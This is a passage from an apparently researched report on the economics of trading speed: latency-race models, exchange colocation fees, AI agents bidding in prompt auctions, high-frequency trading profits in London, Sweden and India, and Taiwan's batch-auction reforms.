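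Suppose fast firms compete for a pot of 10 cents a minute, staying fast costs each firm 1 cent a minute, and anyone can enter. Firms will enter until there are ten, each taking 1 cent from the pot and spending it all on speed. If speed cost 2 cents, five firms would enter and still spend 10 cents between them. In both cases no firm earns rent, but investors pay the full 10 cents, which goes on equipment and skilled staff. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the example of Spread Networks, which invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made the cable obsolete.

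The division changes if one firm is always first, even by a microsecond. It can leave the quoting to slower firms and snipe them at every jump. A slower firm then breaks even only at a half-spread of 1 cent, and the fast firm takes all 10 cents. The fast firm can also quote prices itself, just inside 1 cent, and cancel before anyone can snipe it. Slower firms would lose money by undercutting it, so it again collects almost all 10 cents. The trading record would then show no sniping, only a market maker earning a narrow spread, even though its income came entirely from being first.

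Evenly matched firms find it hard to stop spending on speed. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma: whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by investing, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two firms each earn 5 cents a minute, and an upgrade costs 3 cents a minute. If only one upgrades, it takes all 10 cents and keeps 7 after paying for the upgrade, while its rival earns nothing. If both upgrade, each makes 2 cents instead of 5.

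The calculation doesn't depend on how long a race lasts. Agents that took seconds to react would compete for the same 10 cents as programs that react in microseconds, as long as the market still served whoever came first. The amount at stake depends mainly on how often prices jump and by how much. With 21 investors a minute instead of ten, the half-spread falls to 0.5 cents, but the amount at stake rises only from 10 cents to 10.5. With two jumps a minute and the original ten investors, it rises to about 18.3 cents.

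Private information and speed can both add to the same spread. Suppose only informed traders see one of those two jumps coming, while everyone sees the other at once. Investors still pay about 1.83 cents each, half to the informed traders and half to the fast firms, compared with 1 cent without the race.

### Selling speed

An exchange can take part of the gains from trading because it controls the fastest access to its market. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, found that US stock exchanges earned only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade. They earned several times more from fast data feeds and from colocation, the right to put a trader's computers next to the exchange's own. The paper estimated that the three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from these services in 2015. Assuming growth of 10% a year,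 that would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

Trading is so cheap in the US because the rules let any exchange trade any listed stock and let traders see and reach the best price wherever it is. An exchange that raised its trading fee would therefore lose its customers to another exchange with the same stock. But each exchange is the only seller of fast access to its own market, since a computer next to Nasdaq's servers doesn't help a trader win a race on the New York Stock Exchange.

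The exchanges still cannot take everything, because trading firms can move their business. Suppose six equally fast firms compete for the 10-cent pot across three exchanges, and each earns about 1.67 cents a minute before paying for access. One of them could buy fast access to a single exchange, quote a half-spread of 0.97 cents there, attract all the investors and still make about 1.34 cents. Access to the other two exchanges is therefore worth only about 0.33 cents to that firm, or 0.16 cents each. If all three exchanges charge that much and all six firms pay, the exchanges collect just under 3 cents, or 30% of the pot, and the trading firms keep the other 70%. With 11 firms, the exchanges' limit would be 15%, because a firm that left for a single exchange would give up a smaller part of its income.

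This limit depends on the model's rule that at least two firms must be able to buy fast access on each exchange. Budish, Lee and Shim include it because US law requires exchange fees to be fair and not unreasonably discriminatory. If a platform hosting trading agents had no such rule, it could auction first place to a single operator. Bidders might pay the platform most of the profit at stake, since being first is worth nearly all of it.

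Exchanges also have a reason to keep the races going. An exchange that ended them, for example by clearing orders in batches, would win all the trading and could earn more than 8.3 cents a minute in fees. But if a rival copied the design, competition would bring fees back to zero, and neither exchange would have any speed to sell. For an exchange that now earns 1 cent a minute from speed and discounts future income at 10% a year, changing the design would pay only if rivals took roughly a year or longer to copy it. Budish, Lee and Shim conclude that every exchange may keep the existing design even though any one would win customers by replacing it.

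### Reusing capital

An operator's daily trading profit is

capital × net edge × turnover

where turnover is the number of round trips a day. A round trip turns money into an asset and back again. The net edge is the average profit on a round trip, as a share of the money traded, after fees and losses to better-informed traders. With $10,000 and a net edge of 0.02%, an operator makes $2 a day from one round trip and $1,000 from 500.

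Turnover multiplies an edge but doesn't create one. The edge has to come from a source such as a better forecast, a faster connection or a spread that customers are willing to pay. If the true edge were −0.01%, the same 500 round trips would lose $500 a day. Turnover also multiplies fees, so a platform that charged an extra 0.01% on each round trip would take half the operator's $1,000.

Frequent trading makes a real edge more reliable. Suppose each round trip gains 0.02% on average, with results typically varying by 0.1% around that average. Suppose also that results are independent, though real ones are less so. Someone who makes one round trip a day loses money on about 42% of days. With 500 a day, the average gain is 10% and the typical variation only about 2.2%, so a losing day should almost never happen. The typical loss from uneven bets in the yard-sale model, nf²/2, would be only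 0.025% of capital a day, far too little to offset a 10% gain.

The main limit is how much trading the market can absorb. At 500 round trips, the operator buys and sells $5 million of assets a day. Each purchase tends to raise the price and each sale to lower it, which reduces the edge. The last column of the table assumes that the edge falls steadily as volume grows and reaches zero at $5 million.

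| Round trips a day | Daily volume | Profit with a constant edge | Profit with a shrinking edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2 | $2 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $100 | $90 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $500 | $250 |
| 500 | $5 million | $1,000 | $0 |

If the edge shrinks as the operator trades more, profit peaks at 250 round trips and turns into a loss beyond 500. Even with a constant edge, growth would soon reach a limit. An operator who started with $10,000, earned 10% a day ($1,000 on the first day) and reinvested all of it would double the money about once a week, and after 30 days would need to trade about $87 million a day.

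Once volume is the limit, more capital helps little. Fast turnover can help small operators, because a trader who makes 500 round trips a day needs only $10,000 to trade $5 million, while one who makes a single round trip needs the full $5 million. Capital reuse therefore concentrates profits only if rivals cannot match the turnover or the edge.

Borrowing makes an operator's own wealth matter even less. Suppose the operator adds $90,000, borrowed at 5% a year, to its own $10,000. The loan costs about $12.33 a day. At one round trip a day, trading profit rises from $2 to $20, or $7.67 after interest. At 500 round trips a day, trading profit would be $10,000 if the market could absorb ten times the volume, and the interest would hardly matter. Lenders usually want collateral, which still favours the rich, although blockchain flash loans avoid this by requiring repayment within the same transaction.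 Debt also makes mistakes more dangerous, because with nine dollars borrowed for every dollar owned, a 10% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the operator's own money.

Credit is not always available when traders need it. Glosten and Milgrom assume that market makers have unlimited cash and assets, but acknowledge that profits could not stay at zero if limits on these mattered. When many market makers run short of cash at once, those who still have it can charge a wider spread.

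New competitors are the remaining limit, and whether customers benefit from them depends on how they compete. Suppose the opportunity supports $5 million of daily volume at an edge of 0.02%, worth $1,000, and running an agent costs $50 a day. If operators compete by offering customers better prices, the edge can fall to 0.001%, which just covers one operator's costs and leaves customers the other $950. If they race for fixed price gaps, up to 20 operators can enter and spend the entire $1,000 on running their agents, leaving no profit for themselves and no gain for customers.

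### Bidding to answer prompts

Agents can also compete directly for work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A prompt's value to an agent is the agent's expected reward minus the cost of running its model.

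If one agent values a prompt at 10 cents and its closest rival values it at 9, the first agent can win by bidding just above 9 cents and keep almost 1 cent. If the rival values it at only 4 cents, the first agent can bid just above 4 and keep almost 6. The total value is 10 cents in both cases, and value is lost only when the agent that values the prompt less wins. For example, an agent that values the prompt at 10 cents but doesn't know its rival's value might bid 6 in the hope of a larger profit, and lose to a rival that values it at 7 and bids 6.5. The total value would then be 3 cents lower.

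The price of anarchy is the lowest possible ratio of the value that strategic bidders produce to the value that the best allocation would produce. For first-price auctions in general, it is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the bidders' values are independent, it is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

Close rivals improve the guarantee. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at no less than a fraction α of the average top value. No winning bid can stay below that floor, because the other agent would profit by outbidding it. Nobody bids more than a prompt is worth to them, so the winner's value must also reach the floor. The market therefore secures the fraction α, plus at least 63% of the remainder:

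α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/e)

This guarantees about 82% of the possible value when α is 0.5, and about 96% when it is 0.9. The guarantee is weaker when competition is less reliable. If the 90% floor holds only nine times out of ten, two close rivals leave the general guarantee of 63% unchanged, four raise it to about 74%, and 16 raise it to about 84%.

Actual losses may be much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models, using recorded scores on more than 30,000 prompts. The auctions achieved 99.2% of the possible value, compared with 89.4% from choosing a model by the type of prompt and 78.1% from sending every prompt to the best single model. The simulation gave each agent a good estimate of its own chance of answering correctly, which real agents may not have.

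Profits can be large even when little value is lost. Trivedi and colleagues also compared groups of four models that could produce nearly the same total value but differed in how closely they competed. In the table, the winner's margin is the average share of a prompt's value that the winning agent keeps after paying its bid. The figures for value lost come from a simulation designed to find bad outcomes.

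| Models in the auction | Gap between the two highest values | Winner's margin | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two general models and two weaker ones | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One general model and three weaker ones | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

In the last group, the market loses only about a twentieth of the possible value, yet the winner keeps more than a quarter of what the prompt is worth to it. This margin isn't necessarily rent, because it covers the cost of running the model but not of training it.

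Strong competition between models moves most of the money to the platform. With four similar models, the winner pays the platform nearly 88% of the prompt's value on average. Users gain nothing in this analysis, but only because it assumes they pay exactly what an answer is worth to them. A platform that had to compete for users might return some of its income through lower prices, while one without rivals could keep it.

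The platform can also enter a model of its own and openly bid that model's full value. Other agents then have to beat that bid, which improves the guarantee much as a close rival does. The platform also collects more whenever the other bids would have been low.

These results are all based on the number of bidders, but one operator may own several. If the agents with values of 10 and 9 cents had the same owner and the next-best agent valued the prompt at 4, the owner could hold back its second agent and win with a bid just above 4 cents, raising its profit from 1 cent to almost 6. The best agent would still answer the prompt, so there would be no loss by Trivedi and colleagues' measure.

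## Trading records: who profited from high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computer programs to buy and sell with their own money, often holding a position for only seconds or minutes. They quote prices and also trade against other traders' out-of-date quotes before those quotes can be updated. Regulators hold the most useful records of both activities because those records identify the firm on each side of a trade.

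### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary exchange data leave out failed orders, so a race between traders looks like a single trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London exchange's full message records, which include the replies sent to traders whose orders arrived too late. The UK's financial regulator obtained these records under its legal powers. They contain roughly 2.2 billion messages about the stocks in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest UK companies, over 43 trading days in 2015.

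An event counted as a race if it met four conditions. At least two traders had to act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to try to trade at the quoted price, while the others could do the same or try to cancel the quote. At least one attempt had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The first two messages had to arrive so close together that the second could not have been a response to the first.

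The time limit for this last condition depended on how quickly the exchange had processed the first message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to report a result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to react. A message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first was therefore an independent attempt at the same price, while one that arrived 300 microseconds after it could have been a reply and usually didn't count.

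By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, which covers the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the exchange's computers happened to pass the winner's along sooner. Races in the average FTSE 100 stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

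Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the average race in FTSE 100 stocks made a profit of only about £2, based on the difference between the price in the race and the midpoint between the best bid and ask ten seconds later. The winner's actual profit may have been different, since it may have sold the shares at another time or on another exchange. About a fifth of races lost money when the comparison used the price one second later.

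Across all 350 stocks, the profits came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of everything traded. That is 42p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion a year in shares worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide estimate is much less certain than the UK one because it applies nine weeks of data from one exchange to markets with different rules and firms.

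The same data can be used to estimate how much investors would save without races. Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. In those trades, the average gap between the price and the midpoint was about 3.2 basis points, so removing races would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. This assumes market makers would pass on the whole saving by narrowing their spreads, as they do in the model of latency races.

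Races accounted for about 31% of the price movement against market makers after trades, and all other trading accounted for 69%. Market makers therefore probably lost more to traders with better information or forecasts than to traders who had only reacted sooner to public news.

### Who won the races, and from whom

The top three firms won about 54% of the races in FTSE 100 stocks, and the top six won 82%. The same six were the first losers in about 85% of races, so they were mostly competing with one another. Their shares of wins (21%, 18%, 15% and three of about 9%) imply a Herfindahl index of roughly 1,300, which would be moderately concentrated under American merger guidelines.

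A firm's share of races won can differ from its share of profits, because it can also lose money when others trade against its out-of-date quotes. Aquilina and colleagues traced who traded against whose quotes, and their figures combine as follows.

| Owner of the quote | Taken by a top-six firm | Taken by anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A top-six firm | 31.8% of race volume | 10.6% |
| Anyone else | 47.6% | 10.1% |

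If every pound traded in a race were equally profitable, the top six firms would collect 47.6% of all race profits from other traders and lose 10.6% to them. Their net gain would be 37% of the total, or about 0.2 basis points of the value traded outside races. Nearly a third of race profits would pass from one top-six firm to another. The other traders may include banks and slower trading firms as well as investors, so the 37% may not all come from people's savings.

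The six firms made money in different ways. Four of them won 54% of races but supplied only 11% of the quotes that traders took in races. The other two won 28% and supplied 31%. Speed gave firms surprisingly little protection when they quoted. The top six lost an average of 1.70 basis points on quotes taken in races, compared with 1.93 for everyone else. The top six tried to cancel in about 35% of the races that involved their quotes, while slower firms tried in fewer than 8%.

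### Revenue by firm in Sweden

The London records cover one exchange for nine weeks, which is too short to show whether the same firms keep earning the most. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) follows 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It uses records from the Swedish financial regulator that cover every trading venue and name the firms on both sides of each trade. A firm's daily revenue is what it received from sales minus what it spent on purchases, with any remaining position valued at the closing price.

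Revenue was very uneven across firms. The median firm made 6,990 kronor a day, or about $900 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Firms in the top tenth made at least 61,354 kronor a day, while at least a quarter lost money on average.

Baron and colleagues measured a firm's speed by how quickly it sent an order to trade a stock after another trader took its quote in that stock. They used the shortest delays, which show how fast the firm could react. The fastest firm's delay fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to 10 in 2014. The five fastest firms earned much more than the others, and the very fastest earned the most.

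| Speed rank in a given month | Predicted revenue per day (kronor) |
|---|---|
| Outside the five fastest | 10,894 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| Fastest | 50,984 |

Once the calculation included each firm's rank, its reaction time in microseconds had no clear effect, as the theory of races predicts. The fastest firms made more money because they caught more opportunities, but they earned no more per krona traded than slower firms.

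By these estimates, about four-fifths of the fastest firm's revenue is associated with its speed rank. Speed may not explain all of that, because a firm with better programmers may be both faster and better at forecasting. Two upgrades to the Stockholm exchange's colocation service provide a better test. Three firms moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. The direction of this difference supports the theory, but seven firms are too few to determine the size of the effect.

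In the Swedish data, firms that held larger positions relative to their trading earned considerably less revenue. The median firm's largest position during the day was 18% of the value it traded that day, so it traded between five and six times as much as it held at any one time. For the tenth of firms that reused their capital most, the figure was at most 3%, so they traded more than 30 times as much as they held. Higher turnover could raise revenue, but the cause could also run the other way, since a firm that finds more good trades will turn over its capital more often.

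A high-frequency trading firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above the average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. This is strong evidence of a lasting advantage, whether in speed or in something else, because luck alone would not produce that pattern. In the yard-sale model, luck can make one trader rich, but a lucky month does not predict another.

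The industry also stayed concentrated. The Herfindahl index of daily revenue was between 2,750 and 3,540 in every half-year, with no clear trend. These figures probably overstate longer-term concentration, because Baron and colleagues left out firms that lost money and calculated the index separately for each day, and a firm that dominates one day can earn little the next. The index for trading volume was lower, between 1,860 and 3,040, and fell slightly.

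New competitors did little to change this. In its first month in a stock, a new firm earned about 1,900 kronor less per day from that stock than established firms did. It was typically slower and was more likely to leave. Total high-frequency revenue rose slightly over the five years, even though more firms entered and all the leading ones became faster.

The firms earned little relative to what other traders bought and sold. Baron and colleagues divided the firms' total revenue by the value of those traders' purchases and sales, and got between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points, depending on the month. On a trade of 100,000 kronor, that is 1.1 to 4.3 kronor, less than a tenth of the typical cost of trading at a market maker's quote. The rough London estimate of 0.2 basis points falls within this range. London's headline figure of 0.53 basis points is higher partly because it includes what fast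 firms win from one another, which cancels out in the Swedish total.

### What the firms kept after costs

The Swedish records show revenue but not costs, so Baron and colleagues also collected the public accounts of five trading firms. The table shows how two of them, Virtu and GETCO, spent each $100 of trading revenue.

| | Virtu, 2015 | GETCO, 2009 | GETCO, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue | $758 million | $955 million | $527 million |
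| Brokerage, exchange and clearing fees | $30.70 | $32.10 | $35.30 |
| Communications, data and equipment | $13.40 | $8.30 | $26.30 |
| Interest and other trading costs | $10.50 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Left over | $45.30 | $59.60 | $37.50 |

In the theory of latency races, free entry makes firms spend everything they win on staying fast. These firms kept far more than they would under this theory, which suggests that the leaders earned some rent. But the breakdown doesn't list staff pay separately, though it may be one of the largest costs of competing. It also covers only successful firms with public accounts, so firms that spent heavily and lost are mostly missing.

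GETCO's accounts also show that a leading firm can decline quickly. Its revenue fell by almost half between 2009 and 2012, while its spending on communications, data and equipment rose from about $79 million to $139 million. Baron and colleagues found no clear trend in such fixed costs within firms, but GETCO looks like an exception.

The companies that processed the trades took about a third of revenue in all three columns, whether the trading firm had a good year or a bad one. For Virtu in 2015, that was more than twice what it spent on communications, data and equipment.

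Financial accounts of this kind cannot show how much income came from speed, because they count profits from sniping a rival's outdated quote, forecasting well and earning the spread all as trading revenue. A steady profit also doesn't prove that a firm is winning speed races. Virtu reported only one losing day in 1,238, but frequent trading can produce profits that steady from any real edge.

### What other investors gained

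These profits came alongside savings from automation. Aldridge reports Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld's (2011) finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Algorithmic trading is a broader category than high-frequency trading and includes the programs that pension funds use to split up large orders. The finding is therefore more direct evidence for the benefits of automation than for the benefits of competing on speed.

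The timing also makes it hard to argue that low trading costs depend on a race over the last few microseconds. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as electronic markets replaced human traders. Firms were still measuring their speed in milliseconds around 2010, and only later competed over microseconds and even nanoseconds. Investors had thus received much of the benefit before the most expensive part of the race began, though later gains in speed may still have helped them.

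By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges, according to Aldridge, who cites Menkveld (2013). Market making appears to be competitive in the London data. Outside races, a market maker's quote was about 3.2 basis points from the midpoint, but the price then tended to move against the market maker, leaving only about 0.24 basis points after ten seconds. On a £10,000 trade, that is 24p to cover staff, equipment and fees. This margin leaves little room for rent, so any rent these firms earn from shares probably comes mostly from being first or knowing more.

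Fast traders may also make prices more accurate. Brogaard and colleagues (2014), in Aldridge's summary, found that high-frequency traders traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. Accurate prices help anyone who trades later or uses them to make decisions. This benefit depends on how much longer the error would otherwise have lasted. If a second firm would have corrected the price 10 microseconds later, the first firm's profit is almost entirely a transfer.

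Market makers are also most valuable when other buyers disappear, and high-frequency firms have not always stayed in the market at those times. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share and futures prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. According to Aldridge, Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but amplified it as other traders pulled back. A narrow spread on ordinary days can therefore make a market maker seem more valuable than it is, unless the firm is required to keep quoting when prices are falling.

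### Profits and losses in Indian derivatives

In the London and Swedish share markets, fast firms took a fraction of a basis point from other traders. Losses were far larger in India's market for equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on shares or share indices. Patankar and Rath, two officials at India's securities regulator, analysed every trader in this market for *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (2026). They found that individuals lost about Rs 720 billion in the year to March 2026, before transaction costs. Proprietary traders, firms trading with their own money, made about Rs 440 billion.

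Foreign investors made about Rs 140 billion, companies Rs 80 billion, and mutual funds and partnerships Rs 30 billion each. These gains add up to almost exactly what individuals lost, because one side of a derivatives contract gains whatever the other loses.

A contract can create a surplus by protecting one side from a risk, but hedging probably explains little of individuals' trading here. About 35% of those who traded derivatives during the two years owned no shares or share funds at the end of that period, and 59% of turnover in index options in the latest year took place on the day the options expired.

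The table below adds figures from earlier years. The exact proprietary profits for 2025 and 2026 come from Talukdar (2026), *Proprietary traders' derivatives profits fall in FY26, says Sebi study*. The 2024 profits come from Business Standard, and the 2024 loss from the regulator's earlier study, *Analysis of Profits & Losses in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY22-FY24)*, which combined individuals with some smaller groups.

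| Year to March | Individuals (Rs billion) | Proprietary traders | Foreign investors | Proprietary profits as a share of individual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −610 | 330 | 280 | 54% |
| 2025 | −979 | 460 | about 309 | 47% |
| 2026 | −722 | 445 | 139 | 62% |

Individuals lost 26% less in 2026 than in 2025. Proprietary traders' profits fell by only 3%, while foreign investors' profits fell by 55%. The proprietary category includes foreign-owned firms that trade as members of Indian exchanges, according to TaxGuru's copy of the regulator's summary, so the table can't show how much of the profit went abroad.

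The ten largest proprietary traders earned about 75% of their category's profits, or roughly Rs 330 billion. They also did 85% of the category's options trading, and options produced about 98% of its profits, according to Business Today (2026). These figures imply that the smaller firms made nearly twice as much per rupee traded as the top ten. The largest firms thus led in profits because they traded more, much as the fastest firms did in Sweden.

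Brokers and the government made money from the trades without taking either side. Individuals paid about Rs 250 billion in transaction costs. Brokers received 44% of that, or about Rs 110 billion, and the government collected Rs 66 billion through the securities transaction tax. The brokers' share was not much less than the total trading profit of foreign investors. In a sample of clients from 15 brokers, 87.7% of individuals lost money after these costs.

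The regulator's best-known figure is that "algo entities" made 99% of the profits of proprietary traders and foreign investors. But the term covers any trader that placed a single algorithmic order during the year, even if people made all its other trades. In the year to March 2024, 347 of 626 proprietary traders met this definition and earned 96% of the group's profits. About 13% of the 9.57 million individuals also met it, according to *SEBI's latest analysis of profits & losses in the equity derivatives segment*, a forum summary of the earlier study. That is more than a million people in a market where most individuals lost money, so access to an algorithm was evidently not much of an advantage.

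The Indian figures also don't measure reaction times. Proprietary traders could have profited by reacting first, by pricing options better, or by quoting wide spreads to customers who didn't compare them. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the traders' profits were about $5 billion, close to what Aquilina and colleagues estimated for latency races in share markets worldwide. That estimate excludes derivatives, so races could account for some of the Indian profits. Still, the comparison suggests that customers who trade often and price options badly may be worth as much to a trading firm as a faster connection.

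### Bargaining without a common queue

The London races depended on identical shares, public quotes that anyone could accept, and a single queue for orders. The winner could usually resell the shares within seconds at the new price.

Most of these features are missing when agents bargain over services. Suppose a translation agency's agent offers to translate a contract for $200, and rising demand then pushes the going rate to $230. The offer went to one client, so rivals cannot race to accept it. Even a trader who secured the offer could not resell it, because nobody else needs that contract translated. Aldridge therefore groups negotiation between agents with dealer markets, where prices come from search and bargaining, rather than with exchanges.

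Being first could still matter if the agency had time for only one more job. But the agency can remove that advantage by collecting offers for an hour and choosing the best, and the delay matters little if the work starts next week. A market maker on an exchange can't wait and choose among offers in this way.

Other goods fall between these extremes. A seller can supply the same dataset to many buyers, so one purchase doesn't deprive the next buyer of anything unless the data lose value quickly or the seller grants exclusive rights. Processor time is closer to shares, because an hour on a given type of chip is fairly standard and a platform may post a price that anyone can accept. If the price rose on one platform, agents could race to book hours at the old price on another and resell them. Barring resale would stop traders from doing this, but users would still compete for the cheaper hours.

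Adverse selection should carry over to services more easily than the advantage of speed does. A client who knows that a contract is full of obscure legal terms gains from a translation agency's fixed price of $200, however slowly their agents negotiate. The agency faces the same problem as a market maker dealing with an informed trader, and may raise its price for everyone.

The advantage of volume may also carry over to trade between AI agents, but operators could achieve that volume differently. Sweden's fastest firms earned more by reaching many similar opportunities before their rivals. An operator in a services market could run thousands of negotiations at once without being faster than its rivals in any of them. Its growth would depend on how many principals chose its agents, so reputation, access to customers and control of the platform could matter more than speed.

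Such an advantage would also be harder to detect. Exchanges record failed orders in a standard format, with the time, the price and the firm's identity, but a failed negotiation between two agents may leave only their conversation. To repeat the London study in a services market, a regulator would need the rejected offers as well as the completed deals.

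## Changes of market rules that reduced or restored the value of speed

When an exchange changes its rules, researchers can compare trading in the same shares before and after to see how the rules affect who profits. Records from a single set of rules can't show this. The best case is Taiwan, where the stock exchange first shortened the mandatory wait for orders and then abolished it.

### How a batch auction works

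In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval instead of processing them one at a time, then fills as many as it can at a single price.

Suppose the interval is one second. Buyers have bid for 100 shares at $10.02, 200 at $10.01 and 100 at $9.99. Sellers have offered 100 shares at $9.99, 300 at $10.01 and 100 at $10.02. For each price, the exchange adds up the shares buyers would buy and the shares sellers would sell.

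| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| $10.01 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| $10.00 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

More shares can trade at $10.01 than at any other price, so everyone who trades pays or receives $10.01, including the buyer who bid $10.02. The seller who asked $9.99 sells all 100 shares. The sellers who asked $10.01 split the remaining demand for 200 shares, so each sells two-thirds of what they offered. Their order of arrival doesn't matter in the design that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed.

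Now suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $10.01 when public news raises their value to $10.11. On an ordinary exchange, the first sniper to arrive buys them and makes $10. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the second to cancel. If it doesn't, a sniper who bids $10.01 will have to split the 100 shares with rivals, so it has reason to bid $10.02, and the rivals then have reason to bid more. Competition pushes the price up to about $10.11, and the market maker receives roughly the $10 that the fastest sniper would have made.

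A small lead still matters if news breaks so close to the auction that one trader's order arrives in time and everyone else's messages do not. With an auction every second and a lead of 10 microseconds, typical of the London races, this would happen with about one piece of news in 100,000.

### Taiwan's shorter intervals, 2010 to 2014

Taiwan's exchange ran its main market by batch auction until 2020. It cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 20 in May 2010, to 15 in July 2013, to 10 in February 2014 and to 5 in December 2014. *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality* (Twu and Wang, 2017) compared the six months before and after each cut, using 80 to 89 large stocks.

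Prices did not become clearly more efficient, meaning harder to predict from their own recent movements. But one measure of the cost of trading, the day's price change relative to the value traded, fell by about 40% over the whole period. After adjusting for market conditions, Twu and Wang found that this measure rose slightly when the interval was cut to 20 seconds and fell clearly only with the cuts to 15 and 5 seconds. They had no comparison group of stocks whose interval stayed the same, so other changes over those years may explain part of the result.

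Traders also split up their orders. The average trade shrank from about 70,000 shares to 26,000, while the number of trades per stock rose from about 510 a day to 1,230. Roughly 80% of auctions produced a trade when they were 25 seconds apart, compared with 37% when they were 5 seconds apart. Tseng, a researcher at Yuan Ze University, found that institutional investors in particular priced their orders more aggressively and split them more as the interval between auctions shortened.

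Even five seconds is 500,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond lead, so the cuts provide evidence about the cost of waiting but little about the cost of races.

### Taiwan's move to continuous trading, 2020

On March 23, 2020, the exchange began processing orders continuously, which made small differences in speed valuable. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest stocks from November 2019 to January 2020 with the same stocks from May to July 2020, leaving out the worst of the pandemic's early market turmoil.

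The table splits the cost of buying a share and selling it again into two parts. The first is adverse selection, measured by how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. The market maker keeps the rest, but pays a 0.15% tax on its sales. All figures are in basis points.

| | Batch auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the investor | 22.4 | 23.5 |
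| Adverse selection | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| Left for the market maker | 17.7 | 15.1 |
| Left after tax | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Investors paid slightly more, market makers kept less, and traders who bought or sold just before a price change took more. Market makers' income may not have fallen as far as the last row suggests, because continuous trading let them resell sooner. Measured five seconds after each trade, the after-tax figure under continuous trading was 2.9 basis points.

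Indriawan and colleagues matched each stock with a similar one in South Korea, where trading rules had not changed, to separate the effects of the new rules from those of the pandemic. By this comparison, adverse selection rose by 36%, the part left for the market maker fell by 11%, and the cost to investors rose by 5%. If races caused the whole increase, they would account for about 27% of adverse selection under continuous trading, not far from the 31% in London.

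The rise in investors' costs is less certain than the rise in adverse selection. The adjusted figures imply that adverse selection rose by 1.7 basis points and the market maker's part fell by 1.9. Together these should have lowered the total cost of trading by 0.2 basis points, but it is estimated to have risen by 1.1. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *The Taiwan Monthly*, the exchange also introduced new types of order on the same day, including market orders, which trade at the best available price. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the end of batching.

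Trading volume rose by about 6% relative to Korea. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage generated the extra trades, although their data do not identify the traders. If they are right, the exchange earned more in fees from activity that made trading more expensive for investors. That would give other exchanges a reason to keep continuous trading besides the income from selling fast access.

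Smaller companies' shares seem to have fared differently. According to Aldridge's survey of market design, Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found that the switch made small and mid-sized stocks easier to trade and their prices more efficient. These stocks also rose by more than the market would explain, so their existing owners gained. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more than before.

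The two studies are compatible. Indriawan and colleagues sampled only large companies, and even among these the cost of trading rose mainly in the most active third of stocks and hardly changed in the least active third. Active stocks offer more opportunities for races. In a less active stock, being able to trade at any moment may be worth more than protection from snipers.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is more favourable to the switch. The company, a large market maker that competes on speed, reported that spreads narrowed and the number of shares on offer more than doubled, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found that quoted spreads widened by 13% and slightly fewer shares were available. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. A batch auction has no standing quotes to compare with those of a continuous market, so Indriawan and colleagues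 used the prices of orders left unfilled after each auction.

Taiwan has kept batch auctions for trades smaller than one standard unit of shares, which individuals use heavily. The exchange still matches these orders every five seconds, although in May it was considering a shorter cycle, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

### Delays on incoming orders

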